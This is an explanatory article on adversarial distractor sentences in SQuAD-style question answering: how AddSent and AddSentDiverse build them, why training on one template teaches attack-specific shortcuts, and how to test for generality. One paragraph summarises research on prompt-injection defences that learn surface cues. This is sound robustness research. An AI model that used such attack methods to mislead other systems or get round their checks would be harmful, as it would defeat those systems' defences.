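# Training on varied distractors (paraphrase, entity swap, negation, numbers) to prevent attack-specific shortcuts

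## Distractors, shortcuts and the case for variety

A question-answering model takes a passage and a question and returns an answer. A single extra sentence in the passage can mislead it if that sentence looks like an answer to the question but isn't one. Researchers call such a sentence a distractor. Training on passages that contain distractors, each paired with the correct answer, tends to help too narrowly, because the model learns to recognise the kind of distractor it trained on and little else. Since 2018, several groups have therefore trained on varied distractors, hoping that a model which sees many kinds will have to learn what makes all of them wrong. There are good arguments for and against that hope. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) documents that misleading context still lowers the scores of newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

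### Extractive question answering and its scores

Much of the work on distractors uses extractive question answering, in which the model answers by copying a span, or run of words, from the passage. The standard dataset is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD). Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, paid crowdworkers to write questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and highlight the answers, collecting 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 articles. For example, one paragraph describes precipitation as condensed water vapour that "falls under gravity". When asked what causes precipitation to fall, the model should answer "gravity". It gets no list of options, so it has to choose among all the spans in the passage. Every question in this version of the dataset has an answer in its paragraph, so the model never needs to decline and always returns the highest-scoring span.

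Two scores measure the result, and both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match (EM) is the percentage of predictions that are identical to one of the reference answers. F1 gives credit for overlap, treating the prediction and reference as bags of words. Precision P is the share of predicted words that occur in the reference, recall R is the share of reference words that occur in the prediction, and F1 = 2PR / (P + R). For example, Rajpurkar and colleagues mention two human answers that differ only in inessential words, "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". If the longer one is the reference and a model returns the shorter, EM is 0, precision is 2/2, recall is 2/4, and F1 is 2/3. If a question has several reference answers, the highest F1 counts, and the reported F1 is the average over all questions.

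A model that takes its answer from a distractor usually scores 0 on both measures, though a wrong name that shares a word with the right one still earns some F1. Clean accuracy, the score on the original questions with nothing added, is a poor measure of resistance to distractors. Ho, Meissner and colleagues (2022) note in *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* that Transformer models have overtaken humans on the SQuAD leaderboard but remain brittle on altered passages.

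### Distractors and label validity

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) brought distractors to SQuAD with AddSent, a method that turns an altered question and a fake answer into a sentence and adds it to the end of the passage. A distractor s changes an example from (p, q, a) to (p + s, q, a), where p is the passage, q the question and a the answer. Jia and Liang were targeting a weakness they call overstability, in which a model treats the distractor as equivalent to the sentence that answers the question, despite a large difference in meaning. The weakness familiar from computer vision is the reverse, where a tiny and meaningless change to an image alters the model's output.

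Training on distractors depends on label validity, which means that the original answer *a* is still correct after the distractor is added. The criterion is human judgement, so someone who reads the new passage should still give the original answer. If the label is not valid, a model that gives the distractor's answer has made no mistake, and a model trained on the example learns to prefer one of two equally good answers without any basis in the text.

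In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) name four families of distractor: paraphrases with hedging language, entity swaps, negations and misleading numbers. The definitions below use an invented passage.

> The Harrow Lighthouse stands at the mouth of the Tarn estuary. Ada Finch designed it after two ships sank on the sandbar. Builders finished the tower in 1874. Its lamp burned whale oil until 1911. A museum now occupies the keeper's house.

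The question is "In what year did builders finish the Harrow Lighthouse?" and the answer is 1874.

| Family | Sentence added | Is 1874 still correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged paraphrase: restates the fact with a wrong answer and an expression of doubt | By some accounts, work on the Harrow Lighthouse may have ended in 1871. | Doubtful. Most readers would trust the flat statement over the hedged one, but the two compete. |
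| Entity swap: puts another entity of the same type in place of the right one | Along the same coast, builders finished the Marlow Lighthouse in 1869. | Yes. The sentence concerns a different lighthouse. |
| Negation: denies a wrong answer | Despite the rumour, builders did not finish the Harrow Lighthouse in 1871. | Yes. The sentence rules out a rival. |
| Misleading number: offers a figure of the right type that belongs to another fact | For the record, a storm damaged the Harrow Lighthouse in 1881. | Yes. The year belongs to the storm. |

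The answers in the last column depend on details that are easy to get wrong. An entity swap that changes the year but keeps the lighthouse ("builders finished the Harrow Lighthouse in 1869") contradicts the passage, as does a misleading number offered as an alternative date or a negation aimed at 1874. A hedged paraphrase has to contradict the passage slightly to work as a distractor, and whether the label survives depends on how much weight a reader gives to the hedge. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh illustrate their families with an even harder case. Their passage has the Eiffel Tower built in 1889, the distractor has Gustave Eiffel constructing it in 1887, and the question asks when the tower was built. The label is 1889, but a reader with only those two sentences would struggle to say why.

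The distractor families also overlap. When the answer is a year, a misleading number is itself a wrong entity of the right type, which complicates any experiment that trains on one family and tests on the other.

### Shortcuts and adversarial training

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In its example, a network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. At least three rules solve the task: classifying by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. All three score perfectly on a test set made the same way, so that test set can't be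 used to distinguish them.

Researchers disagree somewhat about which correlations count as spurious. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) collects several competing definitions from the literature on language. *Competency Problems* (2021) gives the strictest, arguing that every correlation between a single simple feature and the label is spurious because no single word determines what a text means. Under this definition, a sound dataset makes every label equally likely given any single feature. This standard is hard to meet but useful for distractors, as the arithmetic below will show.

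SQuAD has its own shortcut: for most questions, the answer is in a sentence whose syntax resembles the question's, so a model can do well by finding the most similar sentence and taking a span of the right type from it. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, attribute the success of distractors to this shortcut. The original training data almost never penalise it. Adversarial training is meant to do so by adding misleading examples with correct labels.

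Strict adversarial training generates new misleading examples at every step, against the current model. Jia and Liang point out that this is practical for images, where fast gradient-based methods exist, but impractical where generating an example is slow, as it is for their distractors. A faster alternative is to generate one batch of distractors beforehand and mix it into the training data. But the batch may follow patterns, such as putting its sentences in one place or drawing its fake answers from a short list, and no later round of generation will change these patterns once the model has learned them. The model can then keep its old shortcut ("choose the sentence that looks like the question") and add an attack-specific one, an exception for sentences that fit the patterns of this batch.

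### The argument for variety

Suppose every passage in a training set has its distractor at the end. The lighthouse passage has five sentences, so its distractor is always the sixth. A model that never answers from the last sentence avoids every distractor in training, and this rule never makes it miss a correct answer there.

If the distractor is instead placed at random in a five-sentence passage, it can go in any of six positions: before the first sentence, in one of the four gaps, or after the last. The sentence in each position is then the distractor with probability 1/6, so position gives no information about which sentence to ignore. Under the fixed scheme, position removes all of that uncertainty, which is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits.

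The distractor's placement also affects where the true answer falls. If the distractor is always appended, the last sentence never holds the answer. Suppose instead that the distractor is inserted at random and the answers are spread evenly over the five original sentences. The answer then comes last if it was in the fifth sentence (probability 1/5) and the distractor went anywhere except the end (probability 5/6), which gives 1/5 × 5/6 = 1/6. The last sentence is equally likely to be the distractor, so a model that always skips it loses, on average, one correct answer for every distractor it avoids.

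In practice, only part of the training data contains distractors, which weakens the positional cue but doesn't remove it. If one passage in five has a distractor at the end, the last sentence is a distractor with probability 1/5 and every other sentence with probability 0. Inserting the distractor at random among six positions makes the probability 1/30 for each.

Wang and Bansal argued for random placement in 2018, taking into account that passages differ in length. A model that reads in both directions can count sentences from the front or from the back. They therefore estimate how strongly position marks sentence *a* of an *n*-sentence passage as the distractor with the score P(X = *a*) + P(Y = *n* − *a*), where X is the distractor's position counted from the front and Y is its position counted from the back. If the distractor always comes last, Y is constant and the last sentence scores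 high in a passage of any length. If it always comes third, X is constant, and the high score goes to the last sentence of a three-sentence passage but to an early sentence of a seven-sentence one. Moving the distractor from the end to another fixed position therefore still leaves a positional shortcut. In their calculations for passages of three, five and seven sentences, random insertion gave nearly equal scores across positions, while insertion in the middle gave lower scores to the beginning and the end.

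The same reasoning applies to words. If every distractor about a person contains the same invented name, that name identifies a distractor with probability 1. If the fake answer is instead drawn at random from 1,000 names that are correct answers elsewhere in the training set, any one name appears in about one such distractor in a thousand. Each name is also the right answer to some other question, so a model that refuses to return it will get that question wrong. In both cases, the method brings the data closer to the standard of *Competency Problems* one feature at a time, until no single feature identifies a distractor and the model has to compare the sentence's claim with the question.

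A result about linear models gives the argument some support. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, study training pairs in which an editor changes a few words to flip the correct label. In one example, changing "eating" to "drinking" in a sentence about two children with a pizza makes a true conclusion false. Changing "two" to "three" would also have made it false. Their model divides features into reliable ones the editor changed, reliable ones the editor left alone, and spurious ones. Within each pair the label flips while the last two groups stay the same, so their correlation with the label cancels and least-squares regression gives them zero weight. This removes the spurious features, as intended, but also the reliable features the editor left alone. Joshi and He prove that when the edited features carry a small enough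 part of the signal, the model has a larger error on shifted data than one trained without edited examples. Distractors, unlike these edits, leave the correct answer unchanged, so the theorem does not transfer directly. The mechanism is still a reason to worry about narrow training sets, because a model gets evidence only about the features that someone chose to vary.

Varying the distractors can make labels invalid. Jia and Liang kept their distractors out of the middle of the passage because a sentence there can separate a pronoun from the noun it stands for. Inserting the Marlow sentence just before "Its lamp burned whale oil until 1911" makes the lamp seem to belong to the Marlow Lighthouse. The passage still answers the question about the year of completion, but it would no longer answer a question about the lamp.

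### The rival prediction

Placing distractors at random positions keeps a model from learning position as a shortcut. It doesn't change the distractors' wording, and shortcuts based on wording are the main weakness of a set with several distractor families.

Each of the four sentences in the table opens with a different phrase: "By some accounts", "Along the same coast", "Despite the rumour", "For the record". A program could produce thousands of distractors from these four templates by filling in new names and years each time and inserting the result at random. (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh illustrate each of their families with a stock phrase of this kind.) A model could fit the data perfectly by following one rule, which is to skip any sentence that begins with one of the four phrases and otherwise answer as before. The rule works even though the data look varied by the standards of the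 previous argument, with four families, changing content and no fixed position. If the families are equally common, each phrase accounts for a quarter of the distractors, and the four together cover them all. If ordinary sentences never use the phrases, each phrase identifies a distractor with probability 1, which restores the 2.6 bits of information that random placement removed.

A model that had learned to check each sentence against the question would do equally well on these data, so we cannot tell the two models apart by their training error. A fifth family with its own phrase would only add one more phrase to the list.

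The outcome then depends on which rule the model acquires more easily, and the general rule is at a disadvantage. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) recounts earlier work on images in which a network, given two equally predictive features, typically favoured the one that was easier to read off from the network's initial state. A fixed string of three or four words is about as easy to read off as a text feature can be, and much easier than whether a sentence attributes the right event to the right lighthouse.

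Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, distinguish a weak feature, which is easy to detect and often occurs with the right output, from a strong feature, which is harder to detect but always occurs with it. One type of counterexample has the weak feature without the strong one, and a second type has the strong feature without the weak one. Jha et al. hypothesize that the first type will make a model give up the weak feature without leading it to adopt the strong one, so the model may move to another weak feature. A distractor is a counterexample of the first type because it resembles the question but does not answer it. The second type would be a sentence that answers the question but looks nothing like it. Templates can generate thousands of distractors, but sentences of the second type generally need a human writer, and adversarial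 training sets seldom contain many.

The prediction holds beyond question answering. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a language model reads. It reports that a model can minimise its training loss by using a surface feature and ignoring the attacker's intent when the feature carries far more information about the training label. A model can learn to rely on a stock phrase even when the phrase is only as informative as the intent, provided the phrase is easier to learn.

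Defenders of variety can reply that four templates are unrealistically few. With fifty wordings per family, the list grows to 200 entries, and the general rule may then be easier to learn. This reply is reasonable, and it implies that variety within each family matters more than the number of families. The outcome would still depend on the size of the model and the amount of data, so it can't be settled in advance by argument. A more direct answer is to use the same phrases in true sentences. If "By some accounts" introduces a correct answer as often as a distractor, the probability that it signals a distractor falls from 1 to 1/2. But someone has to think of every cue that needs this treatment, and *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* doubts that such balancing can rid a dataset of spurious correlations, since too little of it is bound to leave some behind.

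### Three tests of generality

The general rule and the list of phrases give the same results on any data made the same way as the training set, so telling them apart requires data made differently.

A held-out test trains a model on three families of distractors and tests it on the fourth, repeating until each family has been held out. A model that has learned only to handle the families it was trained on should do about as badly on the new one as a model that never saw a distractor. Joshi and He use this design for their edited sentences, with "aligned" test sets that share the training set's type of edit and "unaligned" ones that do not. One of their types, replacing a short phrase, is broad enough to include another, replacing a word, so success on one after training on the other proves little. Entity swaps and misleading numbers overlap in the same way when the answer is a date. The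 held-out family also must not share an incidental feature with the others. If all four put their distractors at the end, a model can pass by ignoring the last sentence. The comparison also needs a model trained without distractors, to check that the held-out family is difficult without that training.

A test on the **same family with its surface details changed** keeps the distractor's logic but changes its wording, position or fake answer. "By some accounts, work on the Harrow Lighthouse may have ended in 1871" might become "A few local histories put the end of the work at 1868". An exchange over a method for studying difficult test sets showed why such a test is needed. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed briefly training a model on a little of the difficult data. If the model then copes, the original training data probably had a gap. Rozen, Shwartz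 and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, objected that the model might have learned the dataset rather than the phenomenon behind it. They kept the phenomenon constant and changed one property at a time between training and test: syntactic complexity, the main verb, or the range of the numbers (30 to 49 in training, 60 to 79 or 200 to 299 in the test). Changing one property at a time also shows which cue the model was using.

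A true sentence that looks like a distractor can show whether a model has learned a shortcut. The third sentence of the lighthouse passage could become "By some accounts, builders finished the tower in 1874" or "Builders did not finish the tower until 1874". The answer is still 1874, and no other sentence gives it. A model that has learned the general rule will still return 1874, but one that avoids hedged or negated sentences will skip this one and return the best remaining span, very likely 1911. Li and colleagues build their diagnostic sets on the same principle. They either place a second harmless task after the first, in the part of the prompt where attacks usually appear, or insert a single word that is common in attacks into a harmless request. Each request with such a word has a twin with a random technical term of similar length in its place, to separate the effect of the suspicious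 word from the effect of any insertion. For the lighthouse, a suitable twin would be "After two winters, builders finished the tower in 1874".

The third test catches a shortcut that the second misses. A model may have moved beyond individual phrases and learned to reject any sentence that contains a negation. It will still resist new wordings of the negation family, because they all contain negations, so it will appear to have learned the general rule. Only a true sentence with a "not" in it reveals the shortcut. But the third test is too easy on its own. A model that has never seen a distractor has no reason to avoid hedges or negations and will answer the rewritten sentences well, so a good score is evidence of generality only if the model also resists the distractors themselves.

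## One distractor template and a varied version of it

In 2017, the best system on SQuAD scored 84.7 F1, not far below the human score of 91.2. Jia and Liang built AddSent to test how much of that performance would remain after adding a sentence to the passage that shared words with the question but didn't answer it. They also trained a model on AddSent's output, but the result was disappointing. The following year, Wang and Bansal explained why and largely fixed the problem.

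### How AddSent works

AddSent makes a distractor in four steps, which Jia and Liang illustrate with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

In the first step, a program changes what the question asks. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of relations between words. It replaces names and numbers with the nearest word of the same part of speech in GloVe, a set of word vectors in which words from similar contexts lie close together. For example, "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" This step protects the label because the finished sentence will answer a question about NBC, so it shouldn't contradict a passage about ABC, whatever fake answer it contains. If the program finds nothing to change, it leaves the passage without a distractor.

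The second step supplies the fake answer. Jia and Liang sorted answers into 26 types and chose one fake answer for each type by hand. If the correct answer is a person, the fake answer is always "Jeff Dean". The correct answer to the ABC question is a proper noun that the software did not recognise as a named entity, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park".

The third step uses about 50 handwritten grammar rules to combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement. One rule turns "What X does Y?" into "The X of [answer] does Y". The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."

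Sentences made this way are often clumsy, so in the fourth step five crowdworkers each write a corrected version. Three others discard any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer, which leaves up to five. AddSent runs the model on each remaining version and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A variant, AddOneSent, picks one of the approved versions at random without running the model.

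### The fall in F1

Jia and Liang tested sixteen published models on 1,000 SQuAD questions. AddSent's distractors lowered average F1 from 75.4 to 36.4. Jia and Liang had developed the method on only four of the models, the single and ensemble versions of the neural networks BiDAF and Match-LSTM (an ensemble combines several trained copies). They did not run the other twelve during development, so tuning the attack to its targets can't explain the fall. The ReasoNet ensemble, which scored highest on the original questions, fell from 81.1 to 39.4. The Mnemonic Reader, the most resistant model, lost about 32 points.

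The same sixteen models average about 47 on AddOneSent, so one sentence chosen without any knowledge of the model accounts for roughly three-quarters of the fall.

People had much less trouble than the models. Their F1 was 92.6 on the original questions, 89.2 with AddOneSent and 79.5 with AddSent. AddSent keeps the worst result from up to five versions of a question, which gives people several chances to make an ordinary slip, so Jia and Liang consider the loss of 3.4 points on AddOneSent the fairer measure. The errors also suggest that the distractors left the labels valid. When one of the four main models changed a correct answer to a wrong one, it took the new answer from the distractor 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people.

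Among the questions that the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly under the AddSent attack, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. The models also withstood the attack more often on short questions. AddSent has to change at least one word, and in a short question that can remove most of the resemblance between the question and the distractor. Both patterns are consistent with a model that looks for the sentence most like the question.

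Jia and Liang also checked 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures by hand to see what AddSent had changed. They found a changed entity name in 75, a changed number or date in 17, and an antonym in 33, with some sentences containing more than one change. These counts cover only distractors that succeeded, so the proportions in the whole set may differ. Still, AddSent's single template already produced a mixture of entity swaps, misleading numbers and antonyms. If such a mixture were enough to teach a general rule, training on AddSent should have taught one.

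### Retraining on one template

Jia and Liang ran only the first three steps and used the uncorrected distractors, because paying crowdworkers to correct one for every training question would have cost too much. They trained a single BiDAF model from scratch on the original data plus examples with these distractors, and a second one on the original data alone.

| Test set | F1 after training on SQuAD alone | F1 after training on SQuAD and raw AddSent |
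|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Retraining raised the model's score on AddSent by 35.6 points, recovering most of what it had lost, and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.7 points. On AddSentMod, it raised the score by only 4.9 points. In AddSentMod, the distractor comes at the beginning of the passage instead of the end, and the fake answers come from a different list, on which the person is "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". Neither difference affects why the distractor fails to answer the question. AddSentMod doesn't seem any harder either, because the model without adversarial training scored about the same on both sets.

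Jia and Liang inferred that the retrained model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. AddSent varied how it altered the question but kept the distractor's position and the list of fake answers constant, and these constant features were easier for the model to use. AddSentMod changed the position and the fake answers at the same time, so the experiment couldn't show how much each had contributed.

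Later work makes the positional explanation more plausible. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained BiDAF and BERT, a pretrained Transformer, on data in which the answer was always at the same sentence position in the passage. The models learned to use that position as a cue and failed when the answer was elsewhere. Training that corrected for position raised BERT's score from 37.48% to 81.64%.

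### AddSentDiverse

Wang and Bansal's AddSentDiverse alters questions the same way AddSent does but changes the two features that AddSentMod had exposed. It inserts the distractor at a random point in the passage and draws the fake answer at random from answers of the same type in the SQuAD training set. The original label stays correct because the distractor still answers the altered question.

Wang and Bansal tested the method on BSAE, which extends BiDAF with self-attention and word representations from a pretrained language model called ELMo. In January 2018, BSAE was the third-best single model on the SQuAD leaderboard. Examples with distractors made up 20% of its training data, a smaller share than in the 2017 experiment, which generated a distractor example for every training question. For comparison, they trained the same model on SQuAD alone and on SQuAD with 20% AddSent examples.

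Besides AddSent and AddSentMod, they used two new test sets that change only the distractor's position. AddSentPrepend puts it first, and AddSentRandom puts it anywhere. All the adversarial scores count the model's worst answer over several distractors for the same question. The table gives F1 scores.

| Training data | Original questions | AddSent | AddSentPrepend | AddSentRandom | AddSentMod | Average |
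|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD alone | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 | 50.20 |
| With AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 | 64.23 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 | 78.19 |

The middle row reproduces the 2017 result with a stronger model, and the extra test sets help separate the two cues. The AddSent-trained model lost 27.6 points when the distractor was moved from the end to the beginning, and another 5.1 when the fake answers were changed as well.

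The model scored 59 on AddSentRandom, close to what the last-sentence shortcut alone would produce. Suppose it scores 79.55 when the distractor comes last and 51.96 when the distractor comes anywhere else. In a five-sentence passage, a random distractor lands at the end one time in six, so the expected score is about 57. This estimate is rough because passages vary in length and the test keeps the worst of several attempts. In 77% of its errors on this set, the model took its answer from the distractor, so it had not learned to check the distractor's content.

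The model trained on AddSentDiverse scored between 76 and 77.5 on all four adversarial sets. On AddSent, it scored 2.6 points lower than the model trained on AddSent. This lower score counts in favour of the method, because AddSent is the only test set on which ignoring the last sentence helps. Clean accuracy fell by 1.16 points, compared with 0.89 for training on AddSent, so varying the distractors lowered it by only a further 0.27 points.

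### Placement and fake answers separately

To study placement, Wang and Bansal trained BSAE on four sets that differed only in where the distractor went.

| Position in training | F1 on AddSent (distractor last) | F1 on AddSentPrepend (distractor first) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60.22 | 79.81 |
| Last | 79.54 | 51.96 |
| Middle | 74.74 | 74.33 |
| Random | 76.33 | 77.38 |

A model trained with the distractor always at one end did well when it appeared there and badly when it appeared at the other end. Training with the distractor in the middle avoided this imbalance but led to lower scores than random placement on both tests, which fits Wang and Bansal's calculations of how strongly each position indicates a distractor.

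Wang and Bansal also used these calculations to predict the results of two more experiments. If the distractor was always the third sentence during training, the model should resist distractors at the end slightly better than distractors at the beginning. If it was always the sixth, the difference should be much larger, because typical SQuAD passages have three to seven sentences and the sixth is usually at or near the end. Training with the distractor third gave scores of 75.47 for distractors at the end and 72.79 for those at the beginning, while training with it sixth gave 77.73 and 64.42. These results are good evidence for the positional account, because the vaguer theory that any change of position helps would not have predicted the difference between them.

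One experiment compared a model trained on AddSentDiverse with a model trained on a version that took its fake answers from a fixed list. On AddSentPrepend, which uses AddSent's usual fake answers, the two models scored 77.45 and 77.37. On AddSentMod, which uses unfamiliar names, the fixed-list model fell to 73.65 and the AddSentDiverse model scored 77.06. So the fixed-list model did learn to reject particular names, but this lowered its score by only three or four points when the names changed.

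F1 on AddSentMod was 46.85 with the distractor always at the end and a fixed list of answers. Random placement raised it to 73.65, and varied answers raised it further to 77.06. Placement therefore accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the improvement. This split is rough, because it might differ if the answers were varied first, and Wang and Bansal don't report AddSentMod scores for varied answers with the distractor always at the end.

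The four training sets in the placement table all seem to have used AddSent's fixed fake answers, although Wang and Bansal describe them as versions of AddSentDiverse, which should mean that the answers varied. The scores for last placement match those of the AddSent-trained model to within 0.01 on both tests, and the random-placement score on AddSentPrepend is within 0.01 of the fixed-list model's. The comparison between positions is sound either way.

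The ablations show that variety worked here by removing two cues that were easy to name and randomise. This is a narrower result than "varied data generalise better". Wang and Bansal knew from AddSentMod which features to vary, and the one that mattered most was unrelated to the distractor's family.

### Antonyms and the remaining errors

Even after this training, BSAE scored 6.5 points lower on AddSent than on the original questions. Wang and Bansal attributed part of this gap to the model's word vectors. These are learned from the contexts in which words occur, and antonyms occur in similar contexts, so the model may barely distinguish "foreign" in the passage from "domestic" in the question. They therefore gave each word in the question and the passage two extra features, one indicating whether a WordNet synonym of the word occurs in the other text and one indicating whether an antonym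 does.

| Model and training | F1 on original questions | F1 on AddSent |
|---|---|---|
| BSAE, SQuAD alone | 84.65 | 42.45 |
| BSAE, with AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 |
| BSAE and word features, SQuAD alone | 84.62 | 44.60 |
| BSAE and word features, with AddSentDiverse | 84.49 | 78.91 |

Wang and Bansal conclude that the features make a model more robust only in combination with adversarial training, because ordinary SQuAD passages contain too few misleading sentences to teach the model to use them. Their table supports this only in part. On AddSent, the features added about as much without adversarial training (2.15 points) as with it (1.96). The combination did make a difference to clean accuracy, where the features recovered almost all of the 1.16 points lost through adversarial training.

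AddSent takes its antonyms from WordNet, and the antonym feature also uses WordNet, so for this family the model receives a signal that is nearly a label for the distractor. The model could use this signal to compare meanings soundly, but it could equally learn the shortcut "avoid any sentence with an antonym of a question word", which would fail on a passage that states the right answer through a contrast. Wang and Bansal tested the extended model only on the original questions and on AddSent. Its good score on the original questions suggests that the shortcut, if the model learned it, did little harm on SQuAD.

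A later study of a different training set shows that this kind of harm can be large. SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that have no answer in the passage, many of which closely resemble answerable ones. *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models* (Tran and Kretchmar, 2024) reports that models trained on it tend to return an empty answer at any sign of contradiction between a distractor and the question, even though the correct answer is still in the passage. In tests of BERT and two related models with AddOneSent and with a negated distractor, average F1 fell by 40.7 points. The loss shrank to 13.2 points after Tran and Kretchmar changed the training objective and gave about a fifth of the answerable questions a second, synthetic answer. Most of the protection came from the second answers, which broke the assumption that a question has one answer or none.

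About 64% of the errors that remained in Wang and Bansal's final model (88 cases) were on questions that it also got wrong without a distractor, so no defence against distractors would have fixed them. In another 33% (46 cases), the model answered from the distractor. Most of these distractors were entity swaps, and some were malformed ones that did answer the question. The word features help little against entity swaps, since "ABC" has no antonym, and Wang and Bansal acknowledge that they did not address this family directly. It is unclear whether the training worked less well on entity swaps than on other families, because they were also the most common alteration in Jia and Liang's count and would probably dominate the remaining errors even if training had reduced every family by the same proportion.

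### Beyond AddSent

All four adversarial test sets used AddSent's altered questions, converted into statements by its grammar rules. The sets varied the distractor's position and fake answer, the same two features that AddSentDiverse had varied in training. The scores show that the model no longer relied on those two cues, but they can't rule out that it relied on another cue common to the whole template.

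One possible shortcut is to reject any sentence that repeats nearly all of the question's words. The clean scores are evidence against this, because SQuAD's true answers often appear in sentences that resemble the question, and a model that avoided those sentences would have lost far more than 1.16 points. Testing for other possible shortcuts required distractors from outside the template.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Robust Adversarial Training Approach to Machine Reading Comprehension*, trained four newer models on AddSentDiverse and tested them on AddSent and four other kinds of distractor. One of these, AddAny, also from Jia and Liang, searches for a meaningless string of ten words, many from the question, that misleads a model. The scores below are for the base version of BERT, which scored 88.4 F1 on the original questions before adversarial training. For each kind of distractor,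 the last column gives the share of the lost F1 that the training recovered.

| Test set | Text added to the passage | F1 before | F1 after | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent | Altered question with a fake answer | 49.9 | 80.4 | 79% |
| AddAny | Meaningless string with question words | 47.8 | 84.9 | 91% |
| AddAnyExtend | The same, with passage words and random words as well | 52.8 | 61.2 | 24% |
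| AddAnsCtx | The answer sentence without the answer | 74.4 | 76.9 | 18% |
| AddNegAns | A negated statement containing a fake answer | 69.9 | 73.5 | 19% |

BERT gained more on AddAny than the most pessimistic reading of AddSentDiverse would predict. AddAny's strings have no grammar, so a model that had only memorised AddSent's template should have gained nothing. BERT seems to have learned more broadly to resist text that repeats the question's words. The benefit was small on the last three sets, which depend less on those words, averaging 1.7 points across all four models. However, some of the models had little left to gain. ERNIE 2.0, the strongest, already scored 89.1 on the negated statements, compared with 92.5 on the original questions.

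The benefit of training on AddSentDiverse also depended on the model. QANet, which had no pretraining, improved only on AddSent, where it gained 25 points. It gained nothing on AddAny and lost between 2.5 and 4.1 points on each of the other three sets.

Liu and colleagues' own method searches for a sequence of word vectors that misleads the current model, converts it into words, inserts the resulting gibberish into the passage, retrains the model, and repeats up to five times. It needs no template and comes close to the strict adversarial training that Jia and Liang had considered impractical for text. It raised BERT's score on AddAnyExtend to 70.7, well above what AddSentDiverse achieved, but training on gibberish prepared the model poorly for the grammatical sentences in AddSent, where it reached only 57.2.

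Combining the two kinds of training data gives slight evidence for variety in the stronger sense. Two of the test sets use distractors that neither kind was designed to imitate. One set copies the answer sentence with the answer removed, and the other uses negated statements. On each set, BERT-base scored 79.2 with the combined data, compared with 76.9 for the better single method. BERT-large gained about two points over its better single method, and ERNIE 2.0 gained at most 0.2. These gains are modest compared with the 30 points that AddSentDiverse added to BERT's score on AddSent.

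Researchers kept using both templates after newer models had replaced the ones they were designed for. *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension* (2020) built further distractors on AddSentDiverse, and *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (2020) adapted AddSent to multiple-choice questions. In *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) used AddSentDiverse to test models that had not been trained on distractors. BERT fell from 87.09 to 32.47 F1, and DeBERTa, a stronger successor, fell from 93.69 to 46.44. A GPT-3.5 model with three worked examples in its prompt fell from 89.64 to 68.04, a much smaller drop than for the models trained on SQuAD. In *Adaptive Distraction*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that distractions from fixed templates had only a limited effect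 on newer language models, and instead used a search that adapts each distraction to the model's behaviour.

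## Four distractor families on a small and a larger model

AddSentDiverse varied a distractor's position and fake answer but made every distractor from the same template. In a January 2026 study that grew out of a University of Texas at Austin course, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh tried a stronger kind of variety by supplementing AddSent with hedged paraphrases, entity swaps, negations and misleading numbers. At the best mixing ratio, these additions lowered the AddSent scores of both models they tested. They attribute the smaller model's loss to its size, but other experiments with the same model point to a shortage of training data. The larger model's scores are suspiciously high, and it may have been trained on the test questions.

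Both models are versions of ELECTRA, a Transformer. During pretraining, a second network replaces some words in a text with plausible alternatives, and ELECTRA learns to identify the replacements. In *ELECTRA* (2020), the small version has 14 million parameters and the base version has 110 million.

### The collapse above 20% adversarial data

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh first looked for the best proportion of adversarial data by training ELECTRA-small for three epochs on five mixtures of SQuAD and AddSent examples. Their baseline, the same model trained on SQuAD alone, scored 53.99 EM on AddSent and 78.16 on the original questions. EM on AddSent rose to 66.57 with 20% AddSent data, but fell below the baseline to 50.90 with 30% and to 45.62 with 50%. EM on the original questions fell to 63.54 with just 10% AddSent data and to 44.87 with 50%.

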